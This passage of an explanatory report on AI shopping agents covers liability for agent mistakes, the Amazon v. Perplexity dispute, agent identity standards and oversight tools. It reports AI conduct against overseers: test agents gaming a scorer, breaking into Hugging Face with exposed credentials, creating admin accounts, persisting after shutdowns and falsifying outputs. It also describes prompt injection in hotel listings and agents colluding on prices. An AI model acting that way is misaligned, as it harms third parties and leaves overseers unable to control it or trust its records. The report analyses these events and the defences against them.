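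The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would help Ruth with the bags, because the airline could hardly blame the software if its agent misled hers. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports a similar view from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission. He said in September that businesses using agents cannot give up responsibility when something goes wrong. Neither the tribunal nor Ferguson settled who pays when a customer's own agent makes the mistake.

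A US case is slightly more relevant to the liability of the company behind the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Mobley v. Workday, in which a job applicant sued a company that supplies software for screening applicants. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the applicant pursue a claim that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. This was an early ruling on whether the case could continue, and it concerned discrimination law, so it is only a rough analogy for Ruth's situation. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is about whether a shopping agent may enter a site at all.

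Ruth might instead argue that the agent is a defective product. The European Union's revised product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Courts can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. They can also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

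But the directive covers individuals only for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, other than the product itself or property used only for work; and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. If an agent tidying Ruth's files destroyed her family photographs, the cost of recovering them could qualify. The $1,780 holiday loss would not, because it is purely financial. Privacy violations and discrimination don't qualify by themselves either. National contract and negligence law may still cover some of these losses. US product liability law has a similar gap, since courts generally leave purely financial losses from a disappointing product to contract law.

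### Four causes of the same loss

Ruth would have her best case against the provider if she wrote "10–13 July" and the agent booked 17–20 July, because her written request proves the mistake. She could claim that the company broke its contract or failed to take reasonable care. The cap on damages might still limit what she receives. Hiring a lawyer would cost more than the $900 at stake, so she would probably have to use a small claims court or arbitration.

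Ruth's claim over the hotel is much weaker if she asked only for somewhere "near the beach". A hotel 40 minutes' drive away is a poor reading of that request, but one 15 minutes away might be reasonable. One fair test is whether a competent human travel agent would have asked her what she meant. Unless the AI agent's choice was clearly unreasonable, Ruth is likely to bear this loss. Providers could reduce such disputes by having agents ask more questions.

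Suppose the hotel's owner hid an instruction in its listing that told AI agents to choose it. Ruth may be able to cancel the contract if she can prove the deception. If an outsider planted the text, she first has to find them. The provider would probably argue that no company can stop every prompt injection, so the dispute would depend on whether it had taken reasonable precautions.

Ruth's rights against her bank depend on how the attacker used the injection. If the attacker used it to make the agent send the payment, the bank can argue that the payment came from an agent Ruth had authorized to act for her. If the attacker used it to get her login from the agent and then made the transfer directly, the transfer is much more likely to count as unauthorized, so she has a much better chance of getting the $2,000 back from the bank.

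In the fourth case, the agent harms a stranger. While looking for rooms, it exploits a flaw in a guesthouse's website and deletes the reservations. The owner has no contract with Ruth or the provider, so the cap in Ruth's contract doesn't limit the owner's claim. But the owner has to find out whose agent it was and then usually prove that someone was careless. The EU directive wouldn't help, because the reservations are business data.

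Blycha and colleagues argue that courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the provider could have predicted this particular action. Since people have published many reports of agents exceeding their instructions, they argue, a company that deploys an agent should expect such harm. California is now testing part of this argument in court. In a suit filed on 16 November 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The allegations include the attack on Hugging Face in July.

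Agents can also harm third parties by cooperating. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a company's purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies to buyers as well as sellers. The company could face an antitrust investigation even if no employee knew about the agreement, and then a dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented it. The law would be harder to apply to agents that all learned to bid low without communicating, because the Sherman Act generally requires an agreement, and similar prices alone don't prove one.

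### Making the cheapest preventer pay

Wagman wants companies and lawmakers to settle in advance who pays, and suggests asking who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose one trip in 200 has the wrong dates and each mistake costs $900, so the average loss is $4.50 a trip. Two checks would each catch 90% of the mistakes. Ruth can check the dates herself in two minutes, which costs her 83 cents if her time is worth $25 an hour, or the provider can spend 10 cents to have a second program compare the booking with her request.

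| Who checks the dates | Cost of checking | Average loss that remains | Total per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| Ruth | $0.83 | $0.45 | $1.28 |
| The provider | $0.10 | $0.45 | $0.55 |

Putting the loss on the provider gives it a strong reason to add the cheaper check, which cuts the provider's cost from $4.50 to 55 cents a trip. It could recover the 55 cents by raising its price slightly. If Ruth bears the loss, the provider has less reason to add the check, and she cannot install it herself.

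The answer changes for the hotel because Ruth can write "within ten minutes' walk of the beach" in a few seconds, which is probably easier than any precaution the provider could take. A rule that puts the loss on whoever could most easily have prevented the mistake therefore has to distinguish between kinds of mistake, and people will argue about which kind occurred. Investigating a $900 dispute in detail could cost more than $900, so a simple rule may be better even if it sometimes puts the loss on the wrong party.

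Wagman cites as a precedent the change card networks made when they introduced chip cards. In the United States, from October 2015, whichever party had failed to adopt the chip had to pay for certain counterfeit-card fraud. A shop that kept its old card reader could therefore be liable for fraud that a new one would have prevented. Many shops upgraded, and criminals shifted towards online purchases, where the chip gave no protection.

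That rule was easy to apply because payment records show whether a shop used a chip reader, but no such record shows whether an agent understood Ruth's wishes. The closest equivalent would be to make a company pay if it failed to check a signed mandate. This would work for dates, prices and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", but not for a preference Ruth never wrote down.

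### Liability for agents that exceed their instructions

At the conference that PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Ruth would then recover the $900 without having to show that the provider had been careless.

Someone still has to establish what the instructions were. The provider usually keeps the conversation log, but it has an interest in the outcome. Ruth might also have changed her mind about the weekend and be trying to get out of a valid booking. A mandate she signed before the agent started would settle both problems for anything it covered. The proposal helps the hotel less, because an agent that makes a bad choice within vague instructions hasn't exceeded them.

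Providers would probably respond by asking users to approve more purchases, which would prevent some mistakes but bring back consent fatigue. Large companies could absorb the remaining claims more easily than small ones. If Ruth ran a free model on her own laptop, there might be no provider to pay the claim.

### A duty of loyalty

An agent can follow its instructions and still favour someone other than its user. Suppose Ruth's agent can book a hotel on the beach, which pays the agent's provider nothing, or one 40 minutes away, which pays a 10% commission. On a $2,000 booking, the provider earns $200 if the agent steers Ruth to the worse hotel, and she can't see why the agent chose it.

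Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty modelled on the rules for financial brokers and advisers. Providers would have to disclose paid influence and meet enforceable standards on whose interests their agents serve, and outsiders could check whether they comply. OpenAI doesn't take a share of purchases made through ChatGPT Wallet, but Wagman notes this could change. Customers already have doubts. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that a group of global banks has warned about the safety of shopping with agents.

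The duty would not cover a booking for the wrong weekend, since a loyal agent can still misread a date. It would also be hard to enforce in a single case, because there are many innocent reasons to choose one hotel over another. An auditor could get better evidence by giving the agent the same request thousands of times, with and without the commission, and comparing its choices. Disclosure alone might achieve little if users don't read it.

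### Insurance

Insurance can turn an occasional large loss into a small regular charge, though it doesn't decide who is responsible. With the figures above, an insurer would need to collect at least $4.50 a trip to cover wrong dates, or 45 cents if the provider also ran its check. Charging providers less if they run the check would give them another reason to run it. A small deductible would keep users from becoming careless.

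The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If a faulty update caused a popular agent to misread dates for a day, 100,000 families might lose $900 each, and the insurer would owe $90 million at once. Insurers can handle such risks by limiting how much they cover for any one product, but they need reliable data to set the limit and the price. Agents change with every update, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to future ones.

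Wagman expects an insurance market to develop once the rules make clear who bears the risk. Blycha and colleagues are more cautious about making companies strictly liable for the agents they deploy, which would mean that victims didn't have to prove carelessness. They warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents at all if they can't manage or insure the risk.

### Autonomy Under Law

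Blycha and colleagues propose building legal responsibility into the systems that agents use. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, an independent registry would link each AI system to at least one identified person or company. A digital legal document, cryptographically tied to each system, would set out what that system may do. Software would check every action against the document and the relevant law before the agent could take it.

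For Ruth's holiday, the document could include her dates and her condition about nonrefundable bookings. The software would check the flights against both and block the purchase or ask for her approval. If it did neither, the records would show which rule it had applied and who was responsible for the agent. The guesthouse owner could use the registry to find that person or company.

Some conditions don't reduce to a simple comparison. The proposal has fixed clauses for conditions such as dates, and a separate process for those that require judging meaning, such as "near the beach". If that process uses a language model, it could make the same mistake as the agent. Translating laws into software would be harder still, because lawyers often disagree about how a law applies to particular facts. The registry could identify the company to sue, but a court might still have to decide whether the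 company owed Ruth anything.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that drafting errors and people outside the system would remain a problem, and that ordinary liability would still apply. They leave open who would run the registry, what legislation it would need, what attacks it would have to withstand, and how well it would work.

They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, and that governments could make registration a condition of taking part in the economy. Such a requirement would need legislation, and US authorities disagree about how far to go. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies have left agents out of their guidance this year, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction. Industry standards are unlikely to fill the gap because, as Wagman points out, every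 company helping to write them would prefer someone else to bear the loss. Courts may have to decide first. In Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, financial services lawyers say that agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

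## Who decides which agents are let in, and who writes the standards?

Ruth may want her agent to shop through her account at a large online store while the store's owner wants to keep agents out. Signatures and mandates don't settle who should get their way. US courts have been considering the question since November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent was entering customers' accounts.

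### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant shops by taking screenshots of the customer's browser window and sending them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Every request to Amazon comes from the customer's own browser.

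Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give the Comet assistant a distinctive User-Agent string, which would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

Amazon argued that covert agents prevent customers from shopping for the best prices and put their data at risk, according to Customer Experience Dive. Perplexity replied that Amazon was denying people the right to have an assistant act for them. Both companies also had money at stake. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports Perplexity's complaint that Amazon wants to show shoppers advertisements and sponsored results, which an agent can skip. Meanwhile, Amazon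 was testing "Buy For Me", a feature in its app that buys products for customers from other companies' websites.

In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On this reading, Ruth's permission is not enough if the site objects. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026), a post on a law blog, argues that this lets platforms use the CFAA to enforce whatever they prefer, though it accepts that they have real interests in preventing fraud and in knowing whether software is using a customer's account.

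The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, sided with Amazon, arguing that a bot has no authorization if it misidentifies itself to get into a password-protected site. EFF, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed jointly with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, which builds open AI models.

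On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. The judges read that word to mean a person or company, and they treated the assistant as a tool. Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, they concluded that the customer was the one accessing the site. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminally liable for using an AI browser.

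The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for agents. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) notes that they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort law. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026), but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August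 ruling depended on how Comet works, so evidence against Perplexity's account could reopen the question. The amended complaint is the last reported step, and the August ruling still stands as of December 2026.

### What a site can still do

The contract claims could matter more than the hacking claim. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a data company, could collect public LinkedIn pages without violating the CFAA. Ropes & Gray point out that hiQ still lost. A lower court found it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

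In a contract claim, the person who broke the agreement may be Ruth, because she accepted the store's terms when she opened her account. The store could close the account or even sue her. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's post appeared, worries that enforcing every such term could expose people to legal trouble for visiting a site in the wrong way, while enforcing none would take away a power site owners need against hostile traffic. He also expects expensive disputes over how much a company can help its users before the company itself counts as accessing the site.

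The August ruling gives developers a reason to run agents on the user's own device, because it protects those agents most clearly. If Ruth's agent runs in a data centre, a travel site gets requests straight from the operator's computers, and the judges did not rule on that arrangement. But agents inside a customer's own browser are also the hardest for a site to recognise.

Amazon can also block an agent without going to court. After Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse, Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September and told customers in a popup that an unauthorized agent had violated Amazon's conditions of use. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

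Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison suits a company that takes orders in its own name and sets its own prices, but it suits Comet less well, because the customer buys directly from Amazon through an existing account. Perplexity's comparison to a human assistant also has a weakness, because a shop that can cope with a few customers' assistants may not cope when an AI company sends a million copies of the same one, all with the same faults.

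### Who gains power when agents must be recognised

Requiring agents to identify themselves gives site owners more control over them. A travel site might use that control to slow down an agent that makes too many searches, while a large store might use it to exclude every agent that competes with its own. In August 2025, Amazon used its robots.txt file to tell bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay out of parts of its site while it was developing its own shopping assistant.

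Small businesses have much less bargaining power than Amazon and Meta, which can each hurt the other's business. If most agent requests come from two companies, as in HUMAN's October count, a guesthouse owner who blocks both loses nearly all customers who use agents. The owner may have to accept whatever terms the two companies set.

Companies that check agents on behalf of sites gain power too. Meunier and Major leave admission to each site and define no way for sites to share their opinions of an agent. This keeps a shared blacklist out of the protocol, but it means an honest operator can't carry a good record from site to site. Cloudflare can fill that gap because it sees traffic to many sites and already labels agents as verified. It also helps write the standard, sells protection against bots, and rents out browsers that agents use. If it changed a default setting from "allow" to "block",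 thousands of site owners might turn away an agent without having considered it.

Card networks could become gatekeepers at the checkout. An operator that wants to pay with substitute card numbers, as ChatGPT Wallet does, needs the networks or their partners to issue them. OpenAI could work directly with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, but a two-person company would probably have to go through an intermediary and accept its conditions.

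While the IETF was discussing a charter for the Web Bot Auth working group, participants warned against creating new choke points, meaning companies that every agent would have to satisfy before it could use the web. The draft avoids this in principle, since anyone with a web address can publish a key and sign requests without permission. Whether choke points appear in practice depends on how site owners treat signatures they don't recognize.

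### Small operators and open-weight agents

Suppose an operator has to apply separately to 1,000 sites, and each application takes half an hour of staff time at $50 an hour. The total cost is $25,000, which is a quarter of a cent per user for an operator with 10 million users and $25 per user for one with 1,000. A single application to a company like Cloudflare would remove most of the smaller operator's disadvantage, so small operators may prefer a central gatekeeper. But they would then depend on it completely, and if its staff rejected them by mistake, they would need a published reason and a way to appeal.

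Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a harder problem. If Ruth runs such a model on her laptop, no company operates the agent. The software's developers could give every copy the same private key, but anyone could extract the key and sign with it, so it would soon be useless for identifying anyone. Ruth could publish her own key at her own web address, but she would lose some privacy and still start with a newcomer's low limit.

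A personhood credential could avoid both problems, but site owners would have to accept it, and they have less reason to build support for a few hobbyists than for Meta. Until sites accept these credentials, Ruth's best option may be to let the agent use her ordinary browser without identifying itself, much as Comet does.

### What each standards body can settle

In February 2026, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative supports industry-led standards, American participation in international standards bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST can bring competitors together and publish advice that government agencies and their suppliers take seriously, but it can't force Amazon to admit an agent or Perplexity to identify one.

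Several private bodies write the specifications. Google developed A2A, a protocol that lets agents exchange messages and tasks, and in June 2025 gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic developed MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools and data, and in December 2025 gave it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation.

| Body | What it can settle | What it leaves to others |
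|---|---|---|
| NIST | Guidance and worked examples on agents' identities and permissions | Whether private companies follow them |
| IETF | The format of signatures and access tokens, so that any site can read them | Which agents a site should admit |
| OpenID Foundation | How a login provider confirms to a service who the user is | How much the user's agent may do there |
| FIDO Alliance | How a person proves on their own device that they approved something | Whether they understood what they approved |
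| MCP's maintainers | How an agent calls a tool or database | Whether the tool is safe |
| A2A's maintainers | How one company's agent gives a task to another's | Who pays if the second agent does it badly |

No single standards body covers all of Ruth's booking. Her login may rely on OpenID Connect, her agent's permissions on OAuth, its connection to tools on MCP, and her approval on a FIDO authenticator. MCP uses OAuth for permissions, so unless its maintainers add a fix, it has the same trouble with subagents as OAuth. Two groups can each write a sound specification and still disagree about what a permission means when it passes from one system to the other.

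### Timetables and delivery

The Web Bot Auth group had a milestone of April 2026 for its standard, but it adopted the current draft only in September. The draft still needs the group's own review, a wider review across the IETF and approval by the IETF's steering group. Internet standards often miss their milestones, and companies have used the system despite this delay. But early users have to change their software whenever the draft changes.

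NIST has kept closer to its announcements, partly because it promised less. The design principles it announced in August appeared in October. But NIST's documents so far contain nothing a developer can install, and the practical guide is a much larger job. The first phase of that work leaves out customers' own agents, so finishing it would not settle a dispute like the one between Amazon and Perplexity.

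### Why adoption is hard

Operators benefit from signing their agents only if sites check the signatures, and sites benefit from checking only if operators sign. Suppose signing costs an operator $50,000 a year, and the operator gains $20 a year from each site that gives signed agents better access. The operator needs 2,500 such sites to break even. Suppose also that checking costs a site $200 a year and saves it $100 for each large operator that signs. The site needs two large operators to sign to break even. If nobody has started, neither side gains by going first, even though both would be better off if everyone took part.

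Large companies can break this deadlock. If Cloudflare started checking signatures for 100,000 sites at once, signing would be worth $2 million a year to the operator in this example. If Meta and OpenAI both signed all their requests, a site would have the two operators it needs. Concentration is therefore the quickest way to get a standard adopted, although it also threatens to create choke points.

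An operator needs more welcoming sites to justify signing if other sites use the signature to keep its agent out. Suppose one very large store would block the agent once the store could recognise it, costing the operator $300,000 a year. The operator would then need 17,500 welcoming sites instead of 2,500. Perplexity faced a similar choice when Amazon asked it to identify Comet, and it had little to gain by agreeing. Site owners who want agents to identify themselves have to offer something in return, such as faster access or a promise not to refuse an agent merely because it competes with their own.

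An operator might still sign if hiding were likely to do it more harm. Operators would have more reason to sign if they faced blocks like the one on Muse, if Amazon won its contract claims in court, or if customers complained that their agents kept failing at checkout.

### Do private standards handle liability badly?

These private bodies have made more progress on identity than on who is liable for mistakes. They have been good at agreeing on how to write and check a signed message, but Web Bot Auth doesn't establish who is behind an agent, and the formats for subagents are unfinished.

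The second half is right about bodies such as the IETF, whose technical standards can't oblige a company to compensate someone it has no contract with. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told the Ninth Circuit that the August ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The association was supporting Amazon, but the uncertainty is real, and changing a signature format wouldn't remove it.

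Card networks are the main exception. They are private, but they were able to make shops without chip readers pay for some fraud because every bank and shop in the network has signed a contract, directly or through another member, and can lose access by breaking it. A standard's force therefore depends on whether it comes with contracts that bind the people who might have to pay. A card network could write a similar rule for agents, making an operator pay if its agent ignored a signed mandate. That rule would divide losses among businesses, but Ruth's protection would still come mostly from consumer law.

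### Governments outside the United States

The European Union has settled a similar conflict in banking. Its second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in 2018, requires banks to let licensed companies see a customer's account or start payments from it if the customer agrees. A bank can't refuse just because it wants customers to use its own app. The outside company must identify itself to the bank with a digital certificate. If a payment was unauthorized, the bank must refund the customer promptly and can then recover the money from the outside company if that company was at fault.

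A similar law for shopping agents would give Ruth a right to use one, give the store a way to recognise it and establish who pays first when something goes wrong. It would also burden small operators. The banking rules require companies offering these services to be licensed or registered and to have insurance or an equivalent guarantee. Someone running an open-weight agent at home could not meet such conditions. Strict rules are also easier to justify for bank accounts than for shops, where a customer has less to lose and can more easily go elsewhere.

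Governments have done less about agents specifically. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agents, which advises organisations to limit what agents can do and to keep people accountable for them. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend, during an investigation, a change to WhatsApp's business terms that excluded other companies' general-purpose AI chatbots. Competition law could also apply to a dominant store that shuts out rival agents while promoting its own. It would rarely help an agent that a small shop turns away, because most such rules restrict only companies with a lot of market power.

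## Which of these systems help people oversee or contain agents?

A store that can recognise Ruth's agent by its signature may also decide to admit it. The same system can therefore give people more control over an agent while also letting the agent do more.

Oversight means seeing what an agent does and being able to correct it. Containment means limiting what it can reach, whether or not anyone is watching. Ruth oversees her agent when she checks a booking before the agent pays for it. Her bank contains the agent by refusing any payment above $450, even if she never looks at her account.

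### Five questions

How much a system helps with either task depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Does it work without the agent's cooperation? A rule that the agent has to enforce on itself fails if a hidden instruction has misled the agent.
2. Does it act before harm occurs, or only afterwards?
3. Who can use it? A guesthouse owner can't press a stop button that only the operator has.
4. Does it still work if someone steals the credentials or runs the agent on private hardware?
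5. Does it also extend the agent's reach?

| System | Works without the agent's cooperation? | Acts before harm? | Who can use it? | Stolen credentials or private hardware? | Extends the agent's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request signing | Only while the agent keeps to the route its operator signs | Mostly helps to trace harm afterwards | Sites | A thief can use a stolen key, and a private agent need not sign | Yes, sites may give signed agents better access |
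| Identity binding | Only where a service demands it | Deters some people, but mostly traces harm | Registries, courts, sites | Fails if the identity is stolen | Yes, it can open accounts and contracts |
| Delegation with revocation | Yes, if the service checks | Yes, and revocation limits further harm | Users, operators, services | Limits what a thief can do, on any hardware | Yes, it opens accounts to the agent |
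| Rate limits | Yes | Slows harm | Services | Work on any hardware, but many accounts get many allowances | No |
| Agent channels | No, the agent has to use the channel | Staff can close one to limit harm | Services | A private agent can use the ordinary site | Yes, they make access faster and easier |
| Payment limits | Yes, if the payment company enforces them | Yes | Users, payment companies | Cap the loss from a stolen token, but not from another wallet | Yes, they usually come with a wallet |
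| Liability | Yes, it acts on people | Deters, but pays afterwards | Injured people, regulators | Only if someone can find the person responsible | Somewhat, by making others readier to deal with agents |

An agent might not cooperate even when its operator does. An honest operator can have its servers sign every request, so identification doesn't depend on the agent. This stops working if the agent finds a way onto the web that bypasses those servers.

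Rate limits are the only system in the table that gives an agent no benefit, but a slower attack can still succeed. Delegation and payment limits can prevent more than rate limits can. They also apply equally to an agent in a data centre and one on a stranger's laptop, because the service or payment company checks them.

### Tools that limit an agent and also equip it

Whether a system helps contain an agent depends partly on what people would do without it. A token that limits Ruth's agent to searches and bookings reduces the agent's power if she would otherwise have given it a password. But if she would otherwise have booked the trip herself, the token gives the agent access to an account it would never have entered.

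A spending limit restricts what an agent can acquire, because an agent without money can't pay for computing power or hire a person. But an amount that is small for a shopper can be large for a program. At two cents an hour for a processor, $20 buys 1,000 hours of computing. Limiting what the agent may buy, and from whom, therefore contains it better than limiting the total. An AP2 mandate does this when it names the two airlines an agent may buy from. An x402 wallet caps its owner's loss, but unless its software adds other limits, the agent can spend the whole balance with sellers the owner doesn't know.

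Official channels for messaging between agents can also both help and hinder oversight. People can read, filter and close these channels, and agents without one may improvise their own. But agents that learn to use an official channel may also become more likely to create unofficial ones. In its technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI says its agents' unauthorized messaging probably grew out of training with an approved collaboration tool, where they had learned that working with other agents was useful.

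### Oversight layers

An oversight layer consists of a monitor that detects when an agent needs correcting and a way for someone to step in, such as by rejecting an action or giving the agent information it lacked. The approval screen in ChatGPT Wallet is a simple example, where the monitor flags every purchase. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could also use such a layer to review the agents of many employees, and that the layer's records could help insurers estimate how often an agent goes wrong.

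The main limit is human attention. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of them. One person can review those 20 false alarms. With 1,200 agents, there are 24,000 a day, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes 200 hours, a full day's work for 25 people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says reviewers may also struggle to follow reasoning spread over many handoffs between agents, even when a company has full access to the system.

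Companies can have another AI model handle most alarms. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. This saves people's attention, but it uses computing power, and a monitor that uses less will usually miss more. The monitor also lets people leave agents running for longer, so the agents can do more.

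Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies could hesitate to offer controls users want if those controls would restrict activities that earn the companies money, such as making purchases or viewing advertisements.

### Closing an agent channel in an emergency

If a malicious instruction starts spreading between agents, a travel site's staff can close its agent channel while people go on booking through the ordinary pages. How much this helps depends on how many agents use such channels. In the earlier example of a spreading injection, each affected agent passed the instruction to two others, so *R* was 2. If a share *s* of that traffic goes through channels that staff can close, closing them leaves

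*R = 2 × (1 − s)*

The outbreak dies out only if *s*, the share of traffic in the channels, is more than half. At 70%, *R* falls to 0.6, but at 40% it falls only to 1.2 and the instruction keeps spreading. Some operators may also program their agents to switch to the ordinary site when a channel fails, which would undo part of the benefit.

Closing a channel cuts off honest users in the middle of a purchase, so a false alarm does harm. A large store could also declare an emergency to keep out a competitor's agent. Someone has to decide in advance who may close the channel, on what evidence, and when it reopens.

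### Rollback and what it can't undo

A rollback reverses something an agent has done. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. Chan and colleagues suggest that two people could agree in advance to cancel a trade between their agents if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. The company running a messaging system could also withdraw a malicious message before more agents read it.

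Rollback works best when one company controls the records. A travel site can restore a deleted reservation from a backup, unless it has since sold the room to someone else. Like revocation, rollback can't retrieve leaked data. It also can't force someone to return a stablecoin payment or undo an injury caused by a robot. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may both fail when agents act quickly and irreversibly.

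One way to help people oversee agents is to delay irreversible actions. For example, a wallet could hold every transfer to a new recipient for an hour so that the user has time to cancel it. Sellers who deliver immediately would dislike the wait, and so would users trying to buy a cheap fare before it disappears.

Like insurance, easy rollbacks can make users careless, and they give the operator less reason to build a good monitor. Chan and colleagues suggest that users could pay a premium or part of each loss in return for access to rollbacks.

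### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident involved hundreds of agents, two well-resourced companies and several attempts to stop the activity. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking ability with an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a piece of software through a particular flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards it uses for customers. It intended the agents to work separately in isolated environments.

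Some of the tasks were apparently impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Agents on the board looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

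The agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many already had the answers to their tasks but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Starting from exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, they ran commands on 41 of the company's machines. Within 13 hours of entering the first, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of this improved their scores.

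People had several chances to stop the activity:

| Date | What people did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the tests and advised that the run didn't need to stop | Agents overloaded an internal service on 4 July |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July |
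| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access | Agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocked the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | OpenAI reported the model family shut down by 23 July, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July |

Hugging Face's intervention may not be the only reason the attack there ended. METR found that many runs, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified, ended early on 12 July for reasons it could not establish.

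METR's account is the best independent evidence, but it has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says its report notes any redaction important to its conclusions.

METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained some falsified actions or outputs, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. In both cases, the agents were trying to change the evidence that an overseer would use, so an oversight layer needs records that agents cannot reach.

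### What would have prevented, slowed or traced the attack

Better monitoring had the best chance of preventing the break-in. OpenAI says its current system, which examines the reasoning that models write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so that result is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch something unfamiliar. Alerts also help only if people act on them. An internal team had noticed both the messaging and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not understand how significant the messaging was.

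OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. At that speed, staff could interrupt an attack that takes 13 hours, but not a payment that takes seconds.

Narrower and shorter-lived credentials would probably have slowed the agents. One agent found 14 exposed user tokens that allowed changes on Hugging Face and shared them with the others. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials enabled much of what the agents did once they could run commands. If the user tokens had expired, the agents would have needed another way in, which they might have found, since they also discovered previously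 unknown flaws. OpenAI had given many agents the same internal credential, which made it harder to see what each one was doing or to cut off a single agent.

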